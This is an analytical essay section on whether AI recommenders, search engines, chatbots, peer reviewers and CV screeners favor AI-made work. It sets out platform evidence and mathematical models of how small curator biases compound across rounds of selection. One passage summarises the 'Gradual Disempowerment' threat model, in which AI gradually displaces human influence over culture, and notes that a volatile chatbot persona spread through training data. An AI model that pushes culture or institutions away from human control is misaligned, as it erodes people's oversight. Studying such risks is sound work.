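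There is some evidence of feedback loops outside simulation. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports such a bias in real data and finds that correcting it made predictions more accurate and recommendations more varied. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy on a large video platform, where showing less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. A platform may therefore have a commercial reason to interrupt a loop, and the simulations of AI content leave out this incentive. Neither study concerned AI-made items.

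A platform could test for the loop directly by giving one group of users a recommender corrected for source bias and another group the usual one, then comparing how much of what each group sees is AI-written over several rounds of retraining. Each recommender would have to train only on its own group's clicks. Otherwise, the clicks produced by one recommender would also influence the other, and the difference between the groups would understate the loop's effect.

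## What deployed systems show

Platforms hold the records that such an experiment would need, but none appears to have published one about AI-made work. Outsiders can still estimate the exposure ratio:

$$\text{exposure ratio} = \frac{\text{AI share of the items shown}}{\text{AI share of the items available}}$$

Suppose a video app has 10,000 clips, 3,000 of them AI-made, and AI clips fill 45 of the 100 places in a feed. The exposure ratio is the AI share of the feed divided by the AI share of the supply, or 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. If 6,000 of the 10,000 clips were AI-made, the same feed would have a ratio of 0.75, and AI clips would be underrepresented relative to their supply. A viewer couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the feed has 45 AI clips in both.

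Even a ratio well above 1 doesn't prove that the curator is biased, because viewers may click on AI clips more often, or producers may tailor their work to the system. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026), for example, describes applicants who rewrite their CVs to get past AI screening. A biased curator could also produce a ratio below 1. If AI-made work is worse on average, the curator could overrate every piece of it and still show very little.

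### Articles in search results and chatbot answers

The best figures for text come from the marketing agency Graphite, which measured the supply of AI-written articles and readers' exposure to them in separate studies. The supply study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, covers a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Three commercial detectors classified each article as mostly AI-written or mostly human-written. The AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

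Graphite tested the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% as AI-written. The detectors missed, on average, between 0.1% and 2% of the articles that three recent models wrote for the test. Nobody had edited those articles, however, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many writers now use AI for only part of the work. The companies that make the detectors gave Graphite access to them.

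For exposure, Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It also covers the articles that ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity cited when they answered questions based on about 1,000 of those terms. This study used a different detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. False alarms matter more here than in the supply study, because a small AI share leaves many human articles to flag by mistake. A standard correction is

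$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

where *f* is the rate of false alarms and *m* is the rate of misses. The table applies it to Graphite's results and takes the AI share of the supply as 50%.

| Where the articles appeared | Reported AI share | Exposure ratio | Corrected AI share | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first two pages | 14% | 0.28 | 10% | 0.21 |
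| Google, first place | 7% | 0.14 | 3% | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT citations | 18% | 0.36 | 14% | 0.29 |
| Perplexity citations | 18% | 0.36 | 14% | 0.29 |

These ratios are weaker evidence against a bias toward AI text than they appear, because they compare articles of different ages. The 50% is the AI share of newly published articles, while Google's results include articles of any age, and nearly all articles from before late 2022 were written by humans. If 60% of the articles in the results predated ChatGPT, the 14% that are AI-written would make up 35% of the newer articles, for a ratio of 0.7. If 72% predated it, the ratio among newer articles would be 1.

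The supply figure may also be too high. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. A sample without them undercounts human work.

Graphite's second test controls for subject. For each search term that returned both AI and human pages, the agency picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The human pages ranked significantly higher. But they may have been older, more accurate or on better-known sites, and any of these could explain the result without a preference for human prose. The test still makes it unlikely that Google's live ranking gives AI text a large net advantage, even though retrievers trained on relevance labels favored it in laboratory tests.

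Chatbots cited AI-written articles somewhat more often than Google listed them, with reported shares of 18% and 14% (an odds ratio of about 1.35). A language model's preference for AI text would produce a difference in this direction, but the chatbot figures cover far fewer terms, which a model had turned into questions. The chatbots may also have retrieved different pages from the ones Google showed. Measuring the answering model's own contribution would require the pages it received but did not cite.

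Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, since it helps companies attract traffic and builds AI marketing tools. It suggests that AI drafts with heavy human editing may do better than fully AI-written articles, but it didn't test that. It also suspects that the AI share of new articles stopped growing because publishers learned that such articles do poorly in search. If so, low visibility in search has limited the supply of AI articles, the opposite of the loop in the recommender simulations.

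### Music uploads and streams

Music has the widest gap between supply and use. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked the listening to collect royalties. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), listening showed no sustained rise to match the growth in uploads.

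Dividing AI tracks' 1% to 3% share of streams by their 50% share of new uploads gives a ratio of 0.02 to 0.06, but this again compares new supply with the use of a whole catalogue. AI tracks' share of the catalogue is a fairer denominator. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that Deezer identified about 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and has 120 million songs available. The article puts this at 1% of the catalogue, but the division gives 11%, which makes the ratio 0.09 to 0.27. Excluding the 85% of AI-track streams that are fraudulent leaves AI tracks with 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams and a ratio of 0.01 to 0.04.

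Even so, streams measure what people play, not what Deezer shows them. People often search for artists they already know, and most new songs by human musicians probably find few listeners too. Deezer also removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. The low ratio reflects this policy, listeners' habits and the quality of the tracks, so it can't show how Deezer's recommender would treat AI music without the policy.

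One figure gives a glimpse of services with other policies. In October 2026, more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% sounds like heavy exposure, but a very small AI share could produce it. If each person had 500 tracks and each track had the same independent chance of being AI-generated, a chance of 0.17% would be enough:

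$$1 - (1 - 0.0017)^{500} \approx 0.57$$

The figure also doesn't show whether a recommender, a search or a friend led people to those tracks.

All these numbers depend on Deezer's own detector, which the company licenses to others. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's statement that it filters 99.9% of AI-made music. To assess the detector, outsiders would also need to know how often it mistakenly flags human music.

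### AI video in search results and feeds

Studies of video have measured fairly carefully how much AI-generated content users are shown, but not how much is posted. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. The hashtags concerned Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, health and history, in English, Spanish, German and Polish. The researchers, who work for the research group AI Forensics, used new accounts so that earlier viewing could not affect the results. Four foundations, including Open Society Foundations and Luminate, funded the work.

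Two people coded each post by eye without seeing its labels or hashtags. After a trial round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those case by case. On TikTok, 25% of the results on the first date and 23% on the second contained AI imagery. On Instagram, only 13 different posts contained any.

The TikTok share is hard to generalize. The researchers chose some topics because AI images of them had already gone viral. On a single date in Poland, the AI share ranged from under 3% for health to over 53% for one search about the pope. Nobody knows how many of the available videos on each topic were AI-made, so an exposure ratio can't be calculated. If half of the new videos about the pope were AI-made, a feed where AI made 25% of the videos about him would show AI videos less often than a curator with no preference would.

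The supply of AI video could well be that high, because a few accounts post it in bulk. Of the 140 different AI videos in one part of the TikTok data, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-made. Stanusch and colleagues describe a strategy in which such accounts automate production, try many variations and learn which ones spread. This strategy can fill the top results with AI video even if the ranking system is neutral.

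In the same study, AI videos among the top 30 results had no strong tendency to rank higher or lower than others. This counts against a large bias in the final ordering, but it doesn't show why those 30 outranked the rest. Users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos. If TikTok's system rewards sharing, users' behavior would give AI videos a small advantage.

Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* counts AI videos in a feed rather than in search results. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and noted the first 500 short videos it was shown. None of the first 16 was AI-made, but 104 of the 500 (21%) were. The report applies its percentages to YouTube's feed in general, although they come from one account. It acknowledges that only Google could say whether the AI videos came from the algorithm's design or from the number of uploads.

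### Peer review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its submissions and reviews, so researchers can compare the scores that human and AI-assisted reviewers give real papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) makes this comparison for the 2024 and 2025 conferences, using a statistical estimate of how much AI contributed to each text. AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

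The extra 0.38 points may not reflect favoritism, because they come from raw averages and the two groups of papers differ in quality. Human-written papers most often scored 6, and AI-assisted papers most often scored 3. AI-assisted reviewers also gave more middling scores. Suppose a reviewer moves every score halfway toward 6, regardless of how the paper was written. A paper that deserves a 5 gains half a point, and one that deserves a 3 gains a point and a half. If AI-assisted papers are weaker on average, their scores will rise more, and the reviewer will seem to favor AI text.

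Language models seem to have favored human-written papers in reviews for ICLR 2026. The detection company Pangram found that submissions with more AI text received lower review scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that AI-written reviews scored fully human papers about a point higher than fully AI-generated ones. Pangram scanned 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews and classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

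AI reviewers may have given the AI-written papers lower scores because those papers were worse. Pangram presents the result as the opposite of earlier findings that models prefer their own writing, but testing that requires a comparison with human reviewers' scores for the same papers. Suppose human reviewers scored the human-written papers two points higher than the AI-written ones, and AI reviewers scored them only one point higher. Relative to human reviewers, the AI reviewers would then favor the AI-written papers by one point, while still giving them lower scores than the human-written ones.

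Detector errors add some uncertainty. In Graphite's test on web articles, Pangram's detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of human texts as mostly AI. If the same rate applied to research papers, up to 360 of the roughly 1,750 submissions that Pangram classified as more than half AI would be false positives. The scan also left out some fully AI-generated papers that the conference had already rejected and removed.

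The controlled tests that found a preference for AI-written abstracts and paper sections compared human and AI descriptions of the same research. Papers submitted to a conference also differ in the research itself. The evidence is compatible with AI reviewers who favor AI prose but still recognize that many AI-assisted papers are weak.

### Screening software for job applications

Estimates of how many employers use AI to assess applicants vary with the definition. Privacy International, a campaign group, cites an estimate that 90% use some automated system to rank or filter candidates. Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 500 recruiters in which 21% said they used AI specifically to screen CVs.

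Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports the most informative test of commercial products. In January and February 2026, investigators posted ten identical job listings for a technologist on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Ten invented candidates with identical CVs applied, one to each listing. They did the same for a legal officer, then repeated the test with CVs written by ChatGPT. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions named no employer or university.

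This commercial hiring software may share the preference for AI-written résumés found in laboratory studies, or it may reward overlap with the job description, since ChatGPT drew on the description's wording to write its CVs. Scores for identical CVs also varied, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. A better comparison would use human-written and ChatGPT-written CVs that list the same employers and degrees and borrow equally from the job description.

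Evidence from employers is anecdotal. In *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* (October 2026), Financial Times columnist Pilita Clark warns that AI screening that favors AI-written applications would make the "hiring arms race" more hazardous for applicants. The Irish Times version, *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026), describes one law firm's experience as revealing. A single firm's experience can show that the problem is worth investigating, but not how common it is. An employer normally sees only one version of each application, so it can't tell whether an applicant scored well because of AI-written prose, a closer match to the posting or better qualifications.

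### What platforms do on purpose

Several music platforms deliberately restrict AI music. Deezer had removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations by August 2026. It has labeled AI albums since June 2025 and plans to let users exclude AI music from search results before the end of 2026. Paste Magazine reports that Deezer also said it would delete AI tracks directly linked to fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Bandcamp bans AI music, and Tidal does not pay for it.

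Such policies can outweigh a hidden preference. Suppose that half of the tracks a recommender could choose are AI-made and that it doubles their odds of selection, so that they fill two-thirds of the places. If the platform first removes a fraction *r* of the AI tracks, the odds become

$$\text{odds} = 2(1 - r)$$

If the detector removes 90% of AI tracks, the odds drop to 0.2 and AI tracks fill 17% of the places. At the 99.9% that Deezer reports, they fill 0.2%. The recommender's preference is the same in both cases and still applies to any AI track the detector misses, so the share of AI tracks depends heavily on how good the detector is.

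Labels are a weaker measure when platforms rely on creators to add them. TikTok requires a label or similar disclosure on realistic AI content, and Instagram requires a label on photorealistic AI video. Stanusch and colleagues found that 58% of AI videos in their first TikTok sample and 41% in their second had no disclosure. On Instagram, only three of the 13 AI posts had a label. TikTok says it can add labels automatically, but in this data it had labeled only one video that way, and creators had added the other labels.

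Companies have commercial reasons for these policies. Fraudulent streams take money from other artists if the platform pays royalties on them, and many customers want more control. In Ipsos's survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to filter it out. YouTube and TikTok also have an incentive to favor AI content, because they offer tools for making it. YouTube's July 2025 update targeted mass-produced and repetitive videos, not AI video as such.

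### Data that would isolate the curator's effect

A platform could separate the effects of policy from those of ranking by recording the AI share of its items at each stage. If *u* is the AI share of uploads, *e* the share among items still eligible after any removals, *r* the share among items that the retriever finds, and *s* the share among items that users see, then

$$\frac{s}{u} = \frac{e}{u} \times \frac{r}{e} \times \frac{s}{r}$$

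Suppose that AI makes up 50% of uploads, 10% of eligible items, 12% of retrieved items and 15% of what users see. Its share changes by factors of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.25 across the three stages, or 0.3 overall. An outsider who knew only the 50% and 15% figures would conclude that the platform holds AI content back, although both ranking stages favor it.

These records would still mix the effect of AI style with differences in age, subject, popularity and quality. To remove those differences, the platform could have a model rewrite a sample of human-written items with the same facts, then run both versions through the live ranking system without showing the rewrites to users. Both versions would have the same date, links and click history, so any difference in score would come from the wording. Having people judge the same pairs would show whether the system's preference is stronger than people's.

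Users can click only on what they see, so their clicks have to be tested separately. A platform could show a small share of users the same items in random order to test whether they choose AI items more often when ranking gives those items no advantage. A conference could run a similar experiment by asking some authors for two versions of a paper, one edited by AI, and randomly assigning each version to human and AI reviewers. Comparing the score gap between versions across the two kinds of reviewer would measure the AI reviewers' preference for AI prose without confusing it with leniency toward weak research.

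## How small biases could compound into cultural selection

A rewriting test like that would measure a curator's preference only once, but the preference may count again in every round if makers imitate the works that the curator selects. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, include this kind of selection in a much larger argument. They argue that AI could reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, without any AI seizing power. (Jan Kulveit also worked on the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues.)

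Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to explain culture. They treat ideas, practices, songs and stories as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of these variants have needed people to spread them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence kept culture roughly in line with human interests. Useful variants, such as recipes and currency, helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful variants spread too, but those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and moderation.

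AI could weaken these links because it can create, pass on and select works itself. The printing press changed how works spread, but people still chose which ones to spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI selection to favor works that AI systems can easily understand and transmit, or that benefit those systems. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out the same personality in other companies' models.

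In the milder outcome they describe, human culture flourishes but loses influence, much as Indigenous artists in North America produce vibrant work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the more extreme one, people no longer understand or benefit from most culture, and AI systems sustain ideologies that harm people.

The evidence supports the claim that AI curators can apply a selection pressure people don't share, but not the further claim that culture would stop serving people. A preference for polished prose could change how every product listing sounds without changing what anyone values. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* notes that when language models summarize stories, they show many of the same biases as people, such as favoring negative information over positive. AI selection may therefore stay closer to human taste in content than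 in style.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) develops the cultural argument. It applies the term in its title only if AI has displaced people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, and people no longer recognize that this has happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Style can drift without such progress, because even a fixed preference can compound.

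### Biased transmission

Researchers who study cultural evolution use the term "direct bias", or "content bias", for a tendency to copy one trait more than another because of the trait itself. *Model 3*, a tutorial on simulating culture, gives the simplest version. Everyone has trait A or trait B. In each generation, everyone meets a random member of the previous one, and anyone who meets an A copies it with probability *s*. If *p* is the share of people with A, the next share is

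$$p' = p + p(1-p)s$$

The second term is the share of people who have B (1 − *p*), meet an A (probability *p*) and switch. If A starts at 1% and *s* is 0.1, A takes nearly 50 generations to reach half the population. The curve is S-shaped because A spreads slowly at first, when there are few A's to copy, and again at the end, when few B's are left to switch.

*Chapter 3 Biased transmission* adds a chance of copying B. Only the difference between the chances of copying A and B affects the average path, so chances of 0.6 and 0.5 give the same average path as chances of 0.1 and 0. AI style could therefore spread even if people kept copying human style almost as readily.

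Both tutorials warn against inferring bias from an S-shaped curve, because other processes also produce such curves. If AI writing spread along one, falling costs might explain the pattern just as well as biased curators.

### Strict cutoffs

From here on, the worked examples use invented numbers. They illustrate how selection works and are not estimates for any real curator.

Suppose that the quality of works follows a bell curve, that AI-made and human-made works are equally good, and that a curator adds a bonus of 0.25 standard deviations to the score of anything AI-made. If AI-made works are rare, they hardly affect the cutoff, and the chance that one of them passes is

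$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi(z - 0.25)$$

where *z* is the cutoff in standard deviations above the average and Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve below a point.

| What the work must do | Human-made | AI-made | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat one human-made work | 50% | 57% | 14% |
| Enter the top 10% | 10% | 15.1% | 51% |
| Enter the top 1% | 1% | 1.89% | 89% |
| Enter the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.225% | 125% |

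A bonus that looks minor in a paired test nearly doubles a work's chance of entering the top 1%. This is because works on a bell curve become scarce so quickly far from the average that many more fall just below a strict cutoff than just above it, and the bonus lifts some of those over.

The audience loses little, since a work that gets in only because of the bonus is at most 0.25 standard deviations below the cutoff. Most of the loss falls on the human makers whose places those works take.

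A bias of fixed size has more effect when the works are closer in quality. If quality varies half as much and the bonus stays the same, the bonus equals 0.5 standard deviations. An AI-made work then wins 64% of pairs and is 3.4 times as likely as a human-made one to enter the top 1%.

The outcome also depends on whether AI-made works vary as much as human ones. Suppose their average quality is the same but their spread is only 80% as wide, because AI produces fewer failures and fewer masterpieces. With the 0.25 bonus, AI works win 58% of pairs against human works and enter the top 10% about as often. But only 0.47% of them enter the top 1%, less than half the human rate. A paired test could therefore show that a curator prefers AI works even though its most selective list is mostly human-made.

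### Successive screens

Selection odds multiply when a work passes through several screens, as in the example of a search engine and the model that cites its results. If AI-made works are 1.5 times as likely as equally good human ones to pass each of three screens, a 10% share becomes 27%:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 1.5^3 = 0.375, \qquad \frac{0.375}{1.375} \approx 0.27$$

The exposure ratio is then 2.7, although no single screen has a ratio above 1.5.

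This multiplication assumes that each screen applies its bias separately. If the same model scores the works once, keeps the top 10% and then keeps the top tenth of those, the two screens amount to one cutoff at the top 1%. With the 0.25 bonus, the AI advantage is then a factor of 1.89, not the 2.28 given by multiplying the top-10% advantage by itself. Three screens that all use one vendor's score may therefore be less biased in total than three that score the works independently but have similar biases.

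Later stages of selection can't fully correct an early mistake. Xu and colleagues point out that an interviewer can still turn down a candidate whom a résumé screen wrongly let through, but a candidate the screen wrongly rejected is out for good. Losses can also spread from one institution to another. In their early draft, Laurito and colleagues note that a gap caused by bias can itself become a statistically valid reason to prefer AI. For example, a lender that looked only at sales records could penalize human sellers even if it had no preference for AI-written text.

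### Popularity and luck

Popularity can magnify an early advantage even when curators do nothing more. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website often known as MusicLab. Their 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

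One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used its downloads as a measure of each song's quality. The other participants also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so the popularity of the same 48 songs could develop independently in each world.

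In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds with download counts listed them from most to least popular. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. It was also less predictable, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

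If a curator gave AI songs a slightly better start, a popularity list could turn some of them into hits. Salganik and colleagues did not test this, since their songs all started equal and no AI took part. Their results also suggest that a curator's bias would be hard to see in a few famous cases. Luck affects success so much that a researcher could learn almost nothing from one AI hit about why it succeeded, and would have to compare many songs or many parallel markets.

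### Repeated rounds

Biased transmission resembles a curator that selects from a supply, followed by makers who imitate what it selected. Let *w* be the curator's weight, meaning how many times as likely it is to select an AI-made work as an equally good human one. If the selected works set the mix of the next supply, then

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

and the odds of AI-made work grow by a factor of *w* in every round. A weight of 1.05 lifts a 10% share to 56% after 50 rounds and to 94% after 100. A weight of 1.5 reaches 56% in only six.

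In a direct comparison, a weight of 1.05 means choosing the AI version 51.2% of the time. An experimenter would need about 13,000 independent comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split. A bias too small for most existing experiments to detect could therefore matter in the long run if nothing opposed it.

How long fifty rounds take depends on what counts as a round. A recommender that retrains every week completes them in less than a year, but a literary prize whose winners influence the next year's books takes half a century.

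Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general result for image and text generators. A model produces several outputs, a curator with a fixed taste picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Each output has a "reward", a number for how much the curator likes it. The average reward (on an exponential scale) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance eventually disappears. The curator gets more and more of what it likes, and the outputs lose their variety. The two-type model behaves the same way. Its change per round is

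$$p' - p = \frac{(w-1)\,p(1-p)}{1 + (w-1)p}$$

With a weight of 1.05, the AI share grows by 0.45 percentage points per round when it is at 10%, by 1.2 points at 50% and by 0.05 points at 99%.

These proofs concern models that train on their own output. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this closed loop from the open loop in society, where a machine-made contribution lasts only if a person or institution selects it. The open loop can run without any retraining, but it includes many curators who disagree.

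### Curators with opposed preferences

Suppose that AI handles a fraction *m* of all selection with weight *r*, and people handle the rest with weight *h*. If both choose from the same supply, the next share is

$$p' = m\,\frac{rp}{rp+1-p} + (1-m)\,\frac{hp}{hp+1-p}$$

With *m* = 0.5, *r* = 1.5 and *h* = 0.7, the AI share settles at two thirds, not 100%. Setting *p′* equal to *p* gives the resting point:

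$$p^* = \frac{m}{1-h} - \frac{1-m}{r-1} = \frac{0.5}{0.3} - \frac{0.5}{0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The mix is stable because human and AI-made work each gain share when they are rare. When nearly everything is AI-made, people still fill half the places, and they choose human works at 1.43 times their share of the supply. AI curators fill the other half and choose human works at 0.67 times their share. The average is 1.05, so the human share grows. When AI-made work is rare, the corresponding average is 1.1, so its share grows too.

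The resting point is very sensitive, however. The table shows where the AI share ends up when AI curators keep their weight of 1.5.

| People's weight for AI-made work | AI does 40% of selection | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

With a human weight of 0.7, both styles survive only if AI does between 37.5% and about 56% of the selecting. Within that range, each percentage point increase in AI's share of the selecting raises the final share of the style it favors by more than five points. A culture could therefore look balanced for years and then lose one style after a modest change in how much of the selecting AI does.

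Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study the general form of this equation in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They prove that two strong and clearly different preferences produce a lasting mix, in which each side's share approaches its share of the selecting. The formula above gives the same result, since *p*\* approaches *m* when each side accepts almost only its favorite. Their proof doesn't cover weights as mild as 1.5 and 0.7, so the two-thirds figure comes from solving the equation directly.

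The researchers also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In each round it made 50,000 pictures, and they kept 2,500 that scored well for a favored category. With one preference, the final pictures had about as much variety as a single category. With two equally frequent preferences, they had as much variety as three evenly used categories, and with five preferences, more than five categories' worth. But when two preferences were split 70/30, variety was almost as low as with one, so a minority of curators may not be enough to preserve its taste.

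People and AI often select in sequence instead, as when a manager picks from an AI's shortlist. Their weights then multiply. The same weights of 1.5 and 0.7 have a product of 1.05, which raises the share of AI-made work from 10% to 56% in 50 rounds and eventually to 100%. Human review of an AI's choices can therefore protect human style less than a separate channel in which people choose from everything.

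*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) finds an even greater imbalance. In its model, a company first filters its model's outputs and the public then chooses among them. When the two have no favorites in common, the company decides which kinds of output survive, and the public only picks its favorites among those. If each step simply multiplied an output's share by a fixed weight, the order would make no difference, because 1.5 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 1.5. The company's advantage seems to come from the assumption that the next model exactly reproduces the company's selection.

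*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a model trained on data chosen by both ordinary users and curators with a different taste. The model still learns to produce what users like if the two tastes are positively correlated, but it may not if they are negatively correlated. Adding real data to the training doesn't reliably solve this problem. AI curators who share people's interest in a good story but prefer smoother sentences could therefore leave readers fairly satisfied while the prose changes.

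More human selection in one place isn't always a remedy. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyze two models that train partly on each other's output. Increasing the share of human-curated data for one model can make it less aligned with its own users in the long run, because the change also alters the other model, whose output the first model then trains on.

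### Testing the assumptions

The repeated model assumes that the curator's bias stays constant, with the same weight in every round. But developers often replace their language models, and the newer shopping models in E-GEO showed no uniform preference for AI rewrites. If the weight changes, the cumulative effect is the product of the weights from all rounds. For example, 25 rounds at 1.05 and 25 at 0.95 multiply to 0.94, which leaves AI-made work slightly rarer than before. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that human preferences also shape how machines evolve. If users abandon assistants whose recommendations disappoint them, the bias may shrink.

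The weight people give AI-made work can also change, and it isn't always below 1, as the human preference for GPT-4's abstracts showed. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research in which contact with AI altered people's perceptual, emotional and social judgments. Familiarity might make people like AI style more. In the example with equal halves, raising the human weight from 0.7 to 0.75 increases the share of AI-made work from two thirds to 100%.

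*Heritable style.* The model also assumes that a work's imitators keep its style. If 5% of them replace an AI style with their own, a weight of 1.05 falls to an effective 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 while AI style is rare, and the style dies out. With a weight of 1.5, the style would easily survive the same loss. Makers also inherit only the style, so a person who learns to write like a chatbot adds to AI-style work without adding to AI-made work.

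Copying can change a work even without selection. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* separates content bias, which only changes how common a trait is, from guided variation, which changes the trait itself and doesn't depend on existing variety. If writers run 1% of the remaining human-style texts through a chatbot each round, AI style grows from 10% to 46% of texts in 50 rounds, even if every curator is neutral. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes experiments on this kind of change, in which models rewrite one another's texts in a chain. The aim is to find "attractors", forms toward which different starting texts converge.

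People may also refuse to pass on what machines produce. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people transmit solutions. It concludes that machine-found strategies last among people if they are non-trivial, learnable and clearly advantageous. A chatbot's phrasing is easy to learn, so its survival may depend mostly on whether curators give it an advantage.

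*Supply that responds to selection.* If part of each new supply comes from makers who ignore what curators select, a weak bias soon stops raising the AI share. Suppose that 10% of every round's supply keeps the original mix of one AI-made work to nine human ones. With a weight of 1.05, the AI share then settles at 16%, instead of rising to 100% as it would in the closed loop. With a weight of 1.5, it still reaches 74%. Ferbach and colleagues similarly find that their generators stay within a bounded distance of the original data when real data enters every round.

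The supply of AI content can also grow without selection. Low production costs explain the growth of AI uploads on Deezer better than any curator's preference does, since few people play these tracks.

### When everyone writes with AI

The curator in the earlier example gave a 0.25 bonus and selected the top 10%. If makers can get that bonus by using AI, their chances of being selected depend on how many others do the same.

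| Makers who use AI | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| Half | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Almost all | 10.0% | 6.3% |

At every stage, a maker does better by using AI. Once nearly all makers use it, the cutoff has risen by the full bonus, and only 10% of users clear it, the same share as before anyone used AI. Because users all receive the same bonus, differences in quality again determine which of them are selected. In the equation for biased transmission, *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero.

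But human style may have disappeared along the way, and the curator's bias hasn't changed. A writer who tries the old style has a 6.3% chance, so few will try it again. An audit of the curator's recent decisions would find no bias, because almost everything it received was in the same style. Xu and colleagues describe a possible "lock-in" of this kind in hiring, where the styles that dominant models favor become entrenched in the applicant pool over repeated cycles, but they did not simulate those cycles.

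Removing the bias at that point would stop the decline of human style but not reverse it. If human style has fallen to 1% when every curator becomes neutral, it would stay at about 1%, apart from random changes. It would recover only if people or curators came to favor it, or if makers revived it from older works.

How much survives may therefore depend on places outside the general competition. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates groups whose members can use AI to different degrees. Heavy use can benefit individuals but crowd out slow, exploratory work that the whole group needs. Competition between groups can favor lighter use, provided the boundaries between groups are strong and light use reduces human variety only slightly. Bandcamp's ban on AI music creates roughly this sort of boundary, though the site's musicians can still imitate what they hear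 elsewhere.
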